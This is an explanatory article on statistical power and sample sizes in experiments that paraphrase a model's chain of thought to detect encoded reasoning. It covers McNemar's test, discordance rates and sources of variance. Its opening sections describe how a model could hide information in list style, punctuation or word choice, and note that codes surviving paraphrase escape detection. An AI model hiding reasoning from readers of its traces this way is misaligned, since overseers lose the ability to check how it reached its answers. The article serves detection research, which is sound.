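# Statistical power and detectable effect sizes in chain-of-thought paraphrase experiments

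## What a paraphrase experiment measures

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. This reasoning is called the model's chain of thought, and a trace is one written chain of thought for one problem. Models often answer more accurately when they write a trace first. Developers also use traces for safety work, reading them or having another model read them to check how a model reached its answer and whether it was considering something it should not do.

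The check works only if the reasoning lies in the meaning of the words. Encoded reasoning is information that a model stores in the wording of a trace and uses later, though a reader cannot see it in the meaning. Anthropic gives an example in the April 2026 system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. A model could store one value by writing a bulleted list and another by writing a numbered list. Suppose a puzzle depends on whether some total is odd or even, and the model works this out internally without writing it down. It lists its next three facts with bullets if the total is even and with numbers if it is odd. A person reading the trace sees only three true facts, but the model recovers the value from the style of the list twenty lines later.

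Lists are only one possible carrier for a hidden code. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) mentions digits hidden in punctuation, spacing or capital letters, and codes made of words, such as a harmless-looking function word that always stands for the same arithmetic operation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) suggests that training could produce such a code without anyone designing it, either by rewarding correct answers while implicitly penalising length, or by penalising certain content and so favouring disguising it.

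A paraphrase experiment tests for encoded reasoning. A paraphraser rewords a trace without changing its meaning, and the researcher checks whether accuracy falls. In the puzzle above, a paraphraser that turns every list into plain sentences would erase the odd-or-even value, and the model would have to work it out again or guess. If accuracy holds, researchers often conclude that the wording carried no hidden reasoning. Accuracy holds in most published results. Lanham and colleagues found it nearly unchanged on almost all their tasks, and Anthropic has reported much the same for its recent models.

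### Reword and continue

In the reword-and-continue design, the model that wrote the trace also has to continue from the paraphrase. Lanham and colleagues ran this design on eight multiple-choice tasks with a 175-billion-parameter model.

1. The model writes a trace for a problem. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces per problem, most of them three to six sentences long.
2. A language model paraphrases the beginning of the trace. One trial rewords the first sentence, another the first two, and so on.
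3. The researchers put the reworded beginning into the prompt in place of the original, and the first model continues reasoning from there.
4. The model gives its final answer, and the researchers compare its accuracy with its accuracy after the original trace.

The paraphraser is not shown the question, so it cannot improve the reasoning by solving the problem itself. The model must regenerate the last part of the trace, because the closing sentences almost always state the answer. If the whole trace were paraphrased, the paraphrase would give the model that answer, and accuracy would hold whether or not the original wording had carried any information.

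Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reworded only the last steps of a trace. This has the problem just described, because when those steps state the answer, a faithful paraphrase states it too. A more demanding version would paraphrase the trace after every step, or every few steps, while the model is still reasoning, so that the model only ever builds on reworded text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers this as a possible requirement on reasoning models, and notes that it is unclear how much it would affect current models.

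### Train on paraphrases

In the train-on-paraphrases design, researchers paraphrase the chains of thought in the training data, rather than when the model uses them. Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example.

1. The researchers collect traces from a model that has been through most of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Anthropic took 9,000 mathematics transcripts from an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview.
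2. Another model, here Claude Sonnet 4, paraphrases these traces.
3. The researchers take two copies of the base model, which has not had the reinforcement learning. They fine-tune one copy (train it a little further) on the original traces and the other on the paraphrased ones.
4. Both copies solve the same benchmark problems and write their own traces as they go. The researchers compare the two accuracies.

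Anthropic sampled 16 answers per question on an internal mathematics benchmark and reported pass@1, the share of individual attempts that are correct. Two months earlier, Anthropic had run the same procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, using 11,000 transcripts and the AIME 2025 problems, which come from an American mathematics competition for school students.

The final test involves no paraphrasing, so the paraphraser cannot leak an answer and can safely reword the whole trace. The inference is less direct, however, because the test is run on two fine-tuned copies and not on the model that might have learned a code. If that model relied on the style of its lists, the first copy could learn the habit from the original traces, while the second could not learn it from the paraphrased traces and should score lower. If a small amount of fine-tuning is not enough for the first copy to learn the code,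 the two will score alike even though the original model uses it. Comparing their accuracy with the original model's helps here, because if both copies fall well short of it, both may be missing something.

### The accuracy gap

The main outcome in both designs is the accuracy gap, Δ, which is accuracy with original traces minus accuracy with paraphrased traces. A positive gap means that accuracy was lower with paraphrased traces. The following example uses invented results for 1,000 problems, with one attempt at each problem under each condition.

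| | Correct with paraphrased trace | Wrong with paraphrased trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with original trace | 745 | 55 |
| Wrong with original trace | 45 | 155 |

Accuracy is 80% with the original traces (745 + 55 problems) and 79% with the paraphrased ones (745 + 45), so Δ is 1 percentage point. The model got 100 problems right under exactly one condition, and their share of the total, here 10%, is the discordance rate, ψ. Only these problems contribute to Δ, because the other 900 were either right under both conditions or wrong under both.

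How much a gap matters depends on the uplift, which is accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy without one. For the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, the uplift was about 15 points on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and less than 1 point on the easier of two sets of school science questions. A gap near zero on the science questions is weak evidence about encoded reasoning, and less informative than the same gap on AQuA, because a paraphrase had almost no uplift to remove.

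### Changed answers

A researcher can also count how many final answers change, whether or not they were correct. Lobo and colleagues report the complement, the share of answers that stay the same after the trace is altered. In the example above, the answer changed on the 100 discordant problems. If the model also switched from one wrong answer to another on 50 other problems, the change rate is 15%.

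That figure means very little on its own, because answers also change when nobody rewords anything. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs from the same starting text can reach different answers. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem on each run, two independent runs will disagree about correctness on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of problems without any paraphrasing. A model that always solves the same 80% of problems and always fails the rest has the same accuracy but a discordance rate of zero. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) treats consistency as a measure separate from accuracy for much the same reason, though it concerns rewordings of the question. It defines consistency as the probability that a model is right on both of two phrasings or wrong on both. The lowest possible consistency depends on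 accuracy. At 80% accuracy it is 68%, which is the consistency of the first model above.

The change rate therefore needs a baseline from plain resampling. To get one in the reword-and-continue design, the researcher cuts the original trace at the same point, keeps its wording and has the model generate a new continuation. If 13% of answers change in this control and 15% change after paraphrasing, the paraphrasing added about 2 percentage points, and the other 13 come from random sampling.

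Compared against a baseline, the change rate can show effects that accuracy does not. If a paraphrase turned as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, the accuracy gap would be zero, but the change rate would still exceed its baseline. This would mean that the wording influenced the answers without making them better on average. Accuracy reflects encoded reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning helps the model get problems right.

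### The probability of the correct answer

The finest-grained of the three outcomes is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On a multiple-choice question the researcher can read this directly, as Lanham and colleagues did for every option. Say the correct option has a probability of 0.95 after the original trace and 0.70 after the paraphrase. It is still the most probable option, so a researcher who scores only the top choice records no change, even though the paraphrase lowered the option's probability by 0.25.

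Liu and colleagues' Paraphrasability score belongs to this family but differs in two ways. First, it tracks the probability of the model's original answer, which may be wrong, so a fall could be an improvement. Second, it compares logarithms of probabilities. If L is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability after the original trace, and L′ is the same quantity after the paraphrase, the score is (L − L′) / (L + L′). Zero means no effect, and values towards −1 mean that the paraphrase made the answer far less likely. Because the score depends only on the ratio of L′ to L, a fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.25 scores about −0.33, and so does a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 (a calculation from the formula, not a result in the paper). The first fall would reduce accuracy a lot and the second hardly at all, so a Paraphrasability score cannot substitute for an accuracy gap.

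### Some statistical vocabulary

An experiment uses a limited number of problems, so the gap it measures differs from the true gap, which is the gap it would measure with an unlimited supply of similar problems. The 1,000 problems above can illustrate the standard terms for this uncertainty.

The null hypothesis is the default claim that a test is designed to reject, which here is that the true gap is zero. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. For example, paraphrasing does no harm, but the paraphrased condition has several more failures by chance and the researcher reports a drop. Researchers usually set their tests so that this happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. A false negative is a failure to reject a false null hypothesis, such as when paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 2 points but the result is not significant.

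The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the gap in the example, it is roughly the square root of the 100 discordant problems, divided by 1,000, or 1 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the experiment were repeated many times. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −1 to 3 points. Because the interval includes zero, the researcher cannot reject the null hypothesis. But the data are about as compatible with a loss of 3 points, at the upper end of the interval, as with a gain of 1 point, at the lower end.

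Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. With a standard error of 1 point and the usual 5% significance level, a test would detect a true gap of 3 points about 85% of the time, but a true gap of 1 point only about 17% of the time (calculated from the normal approximation). A claim that an experiment "has 80% power" is therefore incomplete without the size of the gap.

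The last term, bit, comes from information theory and means the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. If a model writes bulleted and numbered lists equally often, the style of one list can carry one bit, which is enough to encode whether a number is odd or even. With k equally likely styles, a list's style can carry log₂ k bits, so four styles can carry two bits. Unequal frequencies lower this amount. If nine lists in ten are bulleted, a list's style carries just under half a bit on average. Bits can also measure how well a model predicts an answer. A rise in the correct answer's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 is a gain of one bit.

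### What a result of no difference leaves open

An experiment that finds no significant gap may still have missed a real one. In the invented example, the experiment would miss a loss of 2 points about half the time, and a reader who sees only "no significant difference" cannot know that.

What a paraphrase experiment can detect depends on how much of the hidden content the paraphrase removes. A paraphraser that keeps bulleted lists bulleted leaves the code in the opening example intact, and accuracy would hold for that reason alone. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) list codes that survive paraphrasing among the things Anthropic's test cannot detect, in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, a paper on measuring information hidden in ordinary-looking text.

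It also matters how many hidden bits the remaining uncertainty would allow. A single hidden bit in a trace of 1,000 tokens is only 0.001 bits per token, but it is enough to pick the right answer when a question has come down to two options.

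## How many problems it takes to detect a small accuracy drop

The probability that a paraphrase experiment detects a drop in accuracy depends on the size of the drop, the number of problems, and the share of problems on which the two conditions give different results. In the simplest case, the model attempts each problem once under each condition, and the problems are independent. Sampling several answers per problem or fine-tuning several copies of a model adds terms to the calculation.

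### The paired table

With letters in place of the counts, the table from the invented example looks like this.

| | Correct with paraphrased trace | Wrong with paraphrased trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with original trace | a | b |
| Wrong with original trace | c | d |

The b problems are right-to-wrong flips and the c problems are wrong-to-right flips. In the example, b is 55 and c is 45.

With n problems in total, accuracy is (a + b)/n with the original traces and (a + c)/n with the paraphrased ones. Subtracting the second from the first removes a, which leaves

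Δ = (b − c)/n

The discordance rate is the sum of the same two cells, ψ = (b + c)/n.

To find the standard error of the gap, give each problem a score: +1 for a right-to-wrong flip, −1 for a wrong-to-right flip and 0 if the two conditions agree. The gap is the average of these scores. The variance of a single score is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The square is 1 for every discordant problem and 0 for all the others, so its mean is ψ, and the mean of the score itself is Δ. The variance is therefore ψ − Δ², and averaging over n independent problems divides it by n:

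standard error = √((ψ − Δ²)/n)

The Δ² term hardly matters for small gaps. At a gap of 2 points, it is 0.0004, while ψ is 0.10. Dropping Δ² simplifies the standard error to √(b + c)/n, the formula that gives 1 point in the example.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the same variance for a different purpose, which is to test whether a compressed language model is less accurate than the original. The statistical problem is the same because both versions answer the same questions and the suspected drop is small.

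### McNemar's test

If paraphrasing has no effect on accuracy, a discordant problem is as likely to be a right-to-wrong flip as a wrong-to-right one. The number of right-to-wrong flips then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether the split between b and c is too uneven for a fair coin. For a fair coin the difference b − c averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(b + c), so the test statistic is

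z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. (Many papers report z² and compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which gives the same result.) In the example, z = 10/√100 = 1, with a p-value of about 0.32. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the null hypothesis is true. With 100 discordant problems, the split would have to reach 60 to 40 to be significant by this test.

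The formula does not include cells a and d. If the researcher added 9,000 easy problems that the model solved under both conditions, z would still be 1, although the measured gap would shrink from 1 point to 0.1. A large benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a paraphrase if the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails most of its problems.

Kübler and colleagues recommend saving computing time by leaving out problems that a model gets right on every run or wrong on every run. They ran a small Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, and found 5,604 such questions. Dropping these removed almost half the benchmark but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that one kind of compression caused.

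This shortcut is risky in a paraphrase experiment. A model might solve some problems every time because it stores a key value in the style of its lists. These problems never flip when the researcher reruns the original condition, so the shortcut would drop them, even though a paraphrase would break them. Dropping only the problems that the model never solves is safer, since a paraphrase cannot lower accuracy on them.

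### When few problems are discordant

The 1.96 threshold comes from a normal approximation, which is poor when b + c is small. The exact version of McNemar's test uses the binomial distribution of the coin tosses instead. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) gives the two-sided p-value as twice the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in the same direction, capped at 1.

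*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical case with 20 problems. One method solves 8 problems that the other fails, and fails 1 that the other solves. The accuracy gap is 35 percentage points, but the test uses only the 9 problems on which the methods differ. The exact p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or 0.039, while the normal approximation gives 0.020 (both calculated from the paper's counts).

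Five discordant problems cannot produce a significant result in the exact two-sided test. Even if all five are right-to-wrong flips, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Six flips in the same direction are enough, with a p-value of 0.031. On a benchmark of 30 problems with one attempt at each, six right-to-wrong flips lower accuracy by 20 points, so no smaller drop could be significant.

The exact test loses some power because b can only be a whole number, which usually puts the true false positive rate below 5%. A split of 60 to 40 has a p-value of 0.046 under the normal approximation but 0.057 under the exact test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions and favoured the normal approximation and a "mid-p" test over the exact test. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives a p-value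 of 0.046 for the 60 to 40 case.

There is no agreed number of discordant problems at which to switch tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the mid-p test when there are fewer than 20. An experiment with 500 problems and a discordance rate of 5% would have 25 discordant problems, enough to reach either limit.

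### The sample-size formula

Someone planning an experiment needs to know how many problems will detect a given drop with 80% power. A drop is significant if the measured gap is more than 1.960 standard errors above zero. The measured gap varies around the true one, and in 80% of experiments it falls no more than 0.842 standard errors below it. For 80% power, then, the true gap must be 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors. Leaving out the small Δ² term gives

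Δ = 2.802 × √(ψ/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample size, with Δ and ψ written as proportions:

n ≈ 7.85 ψ/Δ²

The table lists the number of problems this formula gives for 80% power in a two-sided 5% test.

| True drop in accuracy | ψ = 5% | ψ = 10% | ψ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,925 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,925 |
| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 628 |

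Halving the drop to be detected quadruples the number of problems needed, while halving the discordance rate halves it. At a discordance rate of 10%, a few hundred problems are enough to detect a 5-point drop, but detecting a 1-point drop takes nearly 8,000.

Each row of the table holds the accuracy drop fixed, so more disagreement makes the drop harder to detect, even though only the discordant problems carry information. A 1-point drop with ψ at 5% means that 3% of problems flip from right to wrong and 2% flip from wrong to right. With ψ at 20%, the shares are 10.5% and 9.5%. The extra flips cancel out in the accuracy difference but add noise to its estimate.

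The formula is least reliable in the bottom left cell. A 5-point drop with a 5% discordance rate is possible only if every flip is from right to wrong, and 157 problems would yield about eight flips, which is few enough that the exact test should be used. The exact test also has about 80% power there, because it reaches significance when there are six or more flips, all in the same direction, and this would happen in about 80% of experiments.

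*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that covers repeated answers and scores other than right or wrong. In one example, the score difference between two models has a variance of 1/9, and 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference. Setting ψ to 1/9 in the formula above gives the same number.

Two choices about the test change the constant 7.85. The first is whether to test in one direction only. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they are looking only for degradation. This lowers the constant to 6.18 and reduces the number of problems needed by about a fifth. Researchers running a paraphrase experiment can justify the same choice if they make it before seeing the data and are willing to treat a rise in accuracy as no drop.

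The second choice is how to handle several tasks. With eight tasks, as in the experiment by Lanham and colleagues, separate tests at the 5% level could produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the constant to about 12.8, so each task needs 63% more problems for the same power (calculated from the normal approximation).

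All these numbers are for detecting a drop. Showing that any drop is smaller than a stated margin takes a separate calculation.

### The cost of independent samples

The paired design gets its efficiency from using the same problems twice. Suppose a researcher instead used original traces on one set of problems and paraphrased traces on another. The variances of the two accuracies would then add up, and the number of problems needed per condition would be

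n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/Δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. At about 80% accuracy the expression in brackets is about 0.32. A 1-point drop therefore takes about 25,000 problems per condition, or 50,000 in all, compared with 7,850 in a paired experiment with a discordance rate of 10%.

The 0.32 replaces ψ. It is also the discordance rate of a model that has an 80% chance of solving every problem on every run, so pairing would gain nothing for such a model. Pairing helps when some problems are easy and others hard under both conditions. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free", because even unrelated models' scores on the same questions tend to be correlated.

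A researcher loses this advantage by treating the two accuracies as independent, which raises the standard error in the invented example from 1.0 to 1.8 points. For a model with 50% accuracy and a discordance rate of 10%, Kübler and colleagues calculate that the same mistake overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

When a paper gives only two accuracies, readers have to use the larger figure because they cannot fill in the paired table. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and had to treat them as independent because only overall accuracies were public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A paired test on the answers to individual questions might have separated some of these models.

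### Estimating the discordance rate from a pilot

The formula requires a value for ψ, which is unknown before the experiment. The best way to estimate it is a pilot study with the same model, paraphraser and sampling settings, on problems of the same kind. The researcher runs both conditions on perhaps 200 problems and counts the discordant ones.

Say the pilot contains 20 flips in 200 problems, which gives an estimate for ψ of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.6% to 15%. For a 2-point drop, the formula gives 1,960 problems at the central estimate, about 1,300 at the lower end and about 2,900 at the upper end. Planning for the upper end protects against running too few problems if the pilot happened to contain few flips.

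A pilot is too noisy to determine what size of drop a study should look for. With 20 discordant problems out of 200, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, larger than many of the gaps at issue. Researchers should instead choose the size by judging how large a drop would matter, which depends on the uplift and on how much hidden content the paraphrase removes.

Without a pilot, the accuracies still give an upper bound on ψ. A right-to-wrong flip requires an error with the paraphrased trace, and a wrong-to-right flip requires an error with the original, so ψ cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. If accuracy is about 95% under both conditions, ψ is at most about 10%.

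Rerunning the original condition without any paraphrasing gives a rough idea of the minimum, since the model's own randomness already causes flips. Kübler and colleagues measured such rates for several models:

- Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped when they reran a model with random sampling switched off and changed nothing, or only the hardware or serving software. Tiny rounding differences can be enough to change an answer.
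- Most compressed versions differed from the original on about 3% to 13% of questions.
- On MMLU-Pro, about 20% of answers flipped when they switched on a modest amount of random sampling.

The rates in the table above are therefore realistic, but a model that samples freely while writing a long trace could exceed 20%.

### Underpowered experiments in language processing

In 2020, before current reasoning models, Card, Henderson and colleagues examined in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* whether experiments in natural language processing had enough data to support the claimed improvements. They estimated the minimum detectable effect for each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that researchers then used to rank models. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a comparison with the best existing model would detect with 80% power.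 They compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result.

| GLUE task | Test examples | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

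On the three smallest test sets, the typical improvement was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues also examined 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers, most of which had not reported a significance test. They predicted that only 46% of these comparisons had 80% power, and that about 51% would have been significant. They estimated these figures with a statistical model of how often two systems agree, because the individual answers were mostly unavailable. The figures describe systems from 2018 to 2020, but power is still calculated the same way.

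In Card and colleagues' worked example, which has the same numbers as one cell of the sample-size table, two models agree on 90% of problems and differ by 2 points in accuracy. In simulations, a test set of 500 problems had about 25% power, and one of 2,000 had nearly 80%. The normal approximation is slightly optimistic here, giving 29% and 81%. Card and colleagues also say that 500 problems would be enough if the difference were 4 points, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of problems. The formula gives 491 problems in both cases.

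In the same simulations, low power also exaggerated the gaps that reached significance. With 500 problems, only unusually large measured gaps were significant, and they averaged 1.9 times the true 2-point gap. With 2,000 problems, significant gaps averaged 1.1 times the true one. A small paraphrase experiment that finds a significant drop is therefore likely to overestimate it.

Card and colleagues advise against calculating power after an experiment from the gap it measured, because this only restates the p-value. A non-significant result will always appear to have had low power when calculated this way. A power calculation is useful when the gap is chosen on other grounds.

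### Minimum detectable effects in recent papers

Some recent papers report the minimum detectable effect next to their results. It comes from the same formula, solved for the gap:

minimum detectable effect = 2.802 × √(ψ/n)

In the invented example, the smallest true drop the experiment can reliably detect is 2.8 points, although a measured gap of only 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 points, would be significant.

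Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. They gave a model two versions of a job, loan or university application that differed in a single trait and compared its decisions with McNemar's test. The decisions differed in 5% to 20% of pairs. For a rate of 20%, they report minimum detectable effects of 8.9 percentage points with 200 pairs and 3.1 points with 1,600. They were testing dozens of traits for each model, so they needed a much stricter significance level. At a level of 0.1%, the minimum detectable effect with 1,600 pairs rises to 4.6 points.

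Ignoring the pairing also made their confidence intervals wider than the data warrant. They calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for independent samples. All 52 biases they report passed the paired test, but the 95% intervals for 17 of them include zero.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tests whether models that answer questions about long videos from a handful of frames do better when the frames are chosen cleverly than when they are evenly spaced. For each comparison, it lists b, c, the discordance rate and the minimum detectable effect. With 200 questions, the main comparison had 37 discordant questions and a minimum detectable effect of 8.5 points. With 900 questions, the minimum detectable effect was 4.1 points. Papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points.

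Discordance varied too much between comparisons for a single figure to describe the whole benchmark. Two ways of choosing frames disagreed on 17.5% to 27.5% of the 200 questions. Adding a transcript or on-screen text to the prompt, with the frames unchanged, flipped only 2.5% to 7.5% of answers, so the minimum detectable effects were smaller, at 3.1 to 5.4 points.

Lin also tested how far results from 200 questions can be trusted. On all 900 questions, the new method of choosing frames was 1.2 points better than even spacing, which was not significant. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the same results. The difference changed sign in 35.8% of the subsets and was significant in only 2.8%. A paraphrase experiment with 200 problems and a discordance rate of 20% would also have low power. It would miss a true drop of 5 points about two times in three (calculated from the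 normal approximation).

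## Sources of noise that more problems do not remove

The sample-size formula divides all the noise by the number of problems, but some noise affects every problem at once. A poor paraphraser or an unlucky fine-tuning run shifts accuracy on the whole benchmark, and a larger benchmark only measures the shifted accuracy more precisely.

### Splitting the variance

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, writes the variance of an evaluation score as a sum of parts. Each part has its own divisor, which depends on how often the researcher repeats the step that causes it. The same approach, applied here to the accuracy gap, gives

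variance of the gap ≈ ω²/n + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(nK) + υ²/(nP) + τ²/M + 2s²/F

| Part | What varies | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| ω² | The paraphrase's effect on the success rate, from problem to problem | More problems (n) |
| σ₁², σ₂² | Whether a sampled answer is right, with original (1) and paraphrased (2) traces | More problems, or more answers per problem (K) |
| υ² | The effect of one particular paraphrase of a trace | More problems, or more paraphrases per trace (P) |
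| τ² | The average gap, from paraphraser to paraphraser | More paraphrasers (M) |
| s² | Accuracy, from one fine-tuning run to the next | More runs per arm (F) |

An arm is one of the two conditions. The reword-and-continue design has no fine-tuning, so it lacks the last part. In the train-on-paraphrases design, chance wording in the training data can affect the fine-tuned copy's performance on every test problem. Adding test problems then does not reduce υ², and the researcher has to make new paraphrases of the training set for each run.

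With one answer per problem in each condition, the first three parts add up to ψ − Δ², the variance from the paired table. A single discordance rate therefore cannot show how much of the noise comes from sampling.

### Several answers per problem

Miller gives the minimum detectable effect when a model answers each problem K times in each condition and the researcher averages the scores for each problem:

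minimum detectable effect = 2.802 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n)

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of one answer's score is p(1 − p), and σ² is the average of this over all problems. Miller's example has 198 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ² is 1/6 in each condition, and the between-problem variance ω² is 1/9. Raising K, the number of answers per problem, from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even with unlimited answers it would be 6.6 points, because ω² does not depend on K.

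(Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates. That correlation actually gives 1/12, and the two results would then be 12.9 and 6.8 points. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3.)

Miller's example compares two different models, which find different problems hard. A reword-and-continue experiment compares a model with itself. If rewording changes nothing, the model has the same success rate on each problem in both conditions, so ω² is zero and only answer sampling remains. The same 198 problems with ten answers each then have a minimum detectable effect of

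2.802 × √((1/6 + 1/6)/(10 × 198)) = 3.6 points

| Answers per problem | ω² = 1/9 (Miller's example) | ω² = 0 (rewording changes nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points | 11.5 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 6.7 points | 1.1 points |

The right-hand column and the bottom row come from Miller's formula. When ω² is zero, only the total number of answers matters, so ten answers to each of 198 problems are as informative as one answer to each of 1,980. Repeating problems is never better than getting the same number of answers to new ones, but it is useful because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce. Some competition benchmarks have only 30 problems.

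On benchmarks that small, scores based on one answer per problem are very noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper end looks too high, since independent answers to 30 problems can produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points, but scores do vary considerably between seeds. Averaging 32 answers per problem greatly reduces this variation. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 competition problems scored this way.

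The repeated answers must also be independent. Some software reuses one random seed for every question in a pass, so all the questions get the same random numbers at each step. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that this pushed a model's answers in a pass towards the same letters. The variance of the letter shares between passes was 11.8 times what independent answers would give. The number of correct answers was no noisier than expected because the gains and losses cancelled, but they may not cancel on a different benchmark. Using a separate seed for each question avoids the problem.

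### When the between-problem term comes back

The 3.6-point figure assumes that ω² is zero, which is exactly true only if rewording has no effect on any problem. A model that uses encoded reasoning probably uses it on only some problems. If a paraphrase lowers the success rate by 90 points on a few problems and does not affect the rest, a 3.6-point average gap adds about 0.031 to ω², roughly the same as the variance that remains from answer sampling at K = 10. Power for that gap falls from 80% to about 51%, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 5.7 points (calculated from the normal approximation). A paraphrase that helps on some problems and hurts on others also raises ω², even if the average gap is zero.

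This extra variance matters only for a claim about problems in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to count only the noise from sampling answers. A paraphrase experiment might therefore show convincingly that rewording hurt the model's performance on the 198 problems tested, but leave the average effect on similar problems uncertain.

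Turning off random sampling can also raise ω², so Miller advises against it even though it removes σ² from the formula. On true/false questions with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, always taking the most probable answer rounds each rate to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In a paraphrase experiment, a rewording that lowers the success rate on one problem from 51% to 49% would then turn a certain success into a certain failure. Repetition cannot average this out, because the model gives the same answer every time. Wang found a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The noise came mainly from the choice of questions at a low sampling temperature (little randomness) and mainly from answer sampling at a higher one, while the total stayed about the same.

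In the train-on-paraphrases design, the two arms are different models even when paraphrasing does no harm, so each will be slightly better than the other at some problems. Wang's measurements suggest that this effect is small for closely related models. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on 500 software-repair tasks, the between-problem standard error was about a sixth of the standard error from answer sampling. With that ratio, the 3.6 points in the example would become 4.1. For unrelated finished models tested on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the between-problem standard error was typically less than half the standard error from answer sampling.

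### Several paraphrases of one trace

Repeated answers and repeated paraphrases produce more rows of data than there are problems. A standard error that treats all N rows as independent will usually be too small. A clustered standard error corrects this by grouping the rows that belong together:

clustered standard error = (1/N) × √(sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²)

A row's deviation is its score minus the overall average. If the rows in a group deviate independently, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they deviate in the same direction, the group totals grow, and so does the standard error.

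Miller measured the difference for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
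| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, so the 2,500 MGSM questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. These ratios are for a single model's score. The ratio can be lower for an accuracy gap, because some of the shared difficulty cancels.

Comparisons that share an original answer also share its sampling noise, which does not average out across paraphrases. Suppose a researcher paraphrases one trace five times for each of 200 problems, samples one answer after each paraphrase, and compares all five with a single answer from the original trace. If the model got the original answer right by luck, that luck affects all five comparisons. Even if paraphrasing has no effect, the variance of the accuracy gap is three times what it would be with 1,000 independent comparisons, so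 the correct standard error is 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independence. The 1,000 comparisons are as informative as about 333 independent ones.

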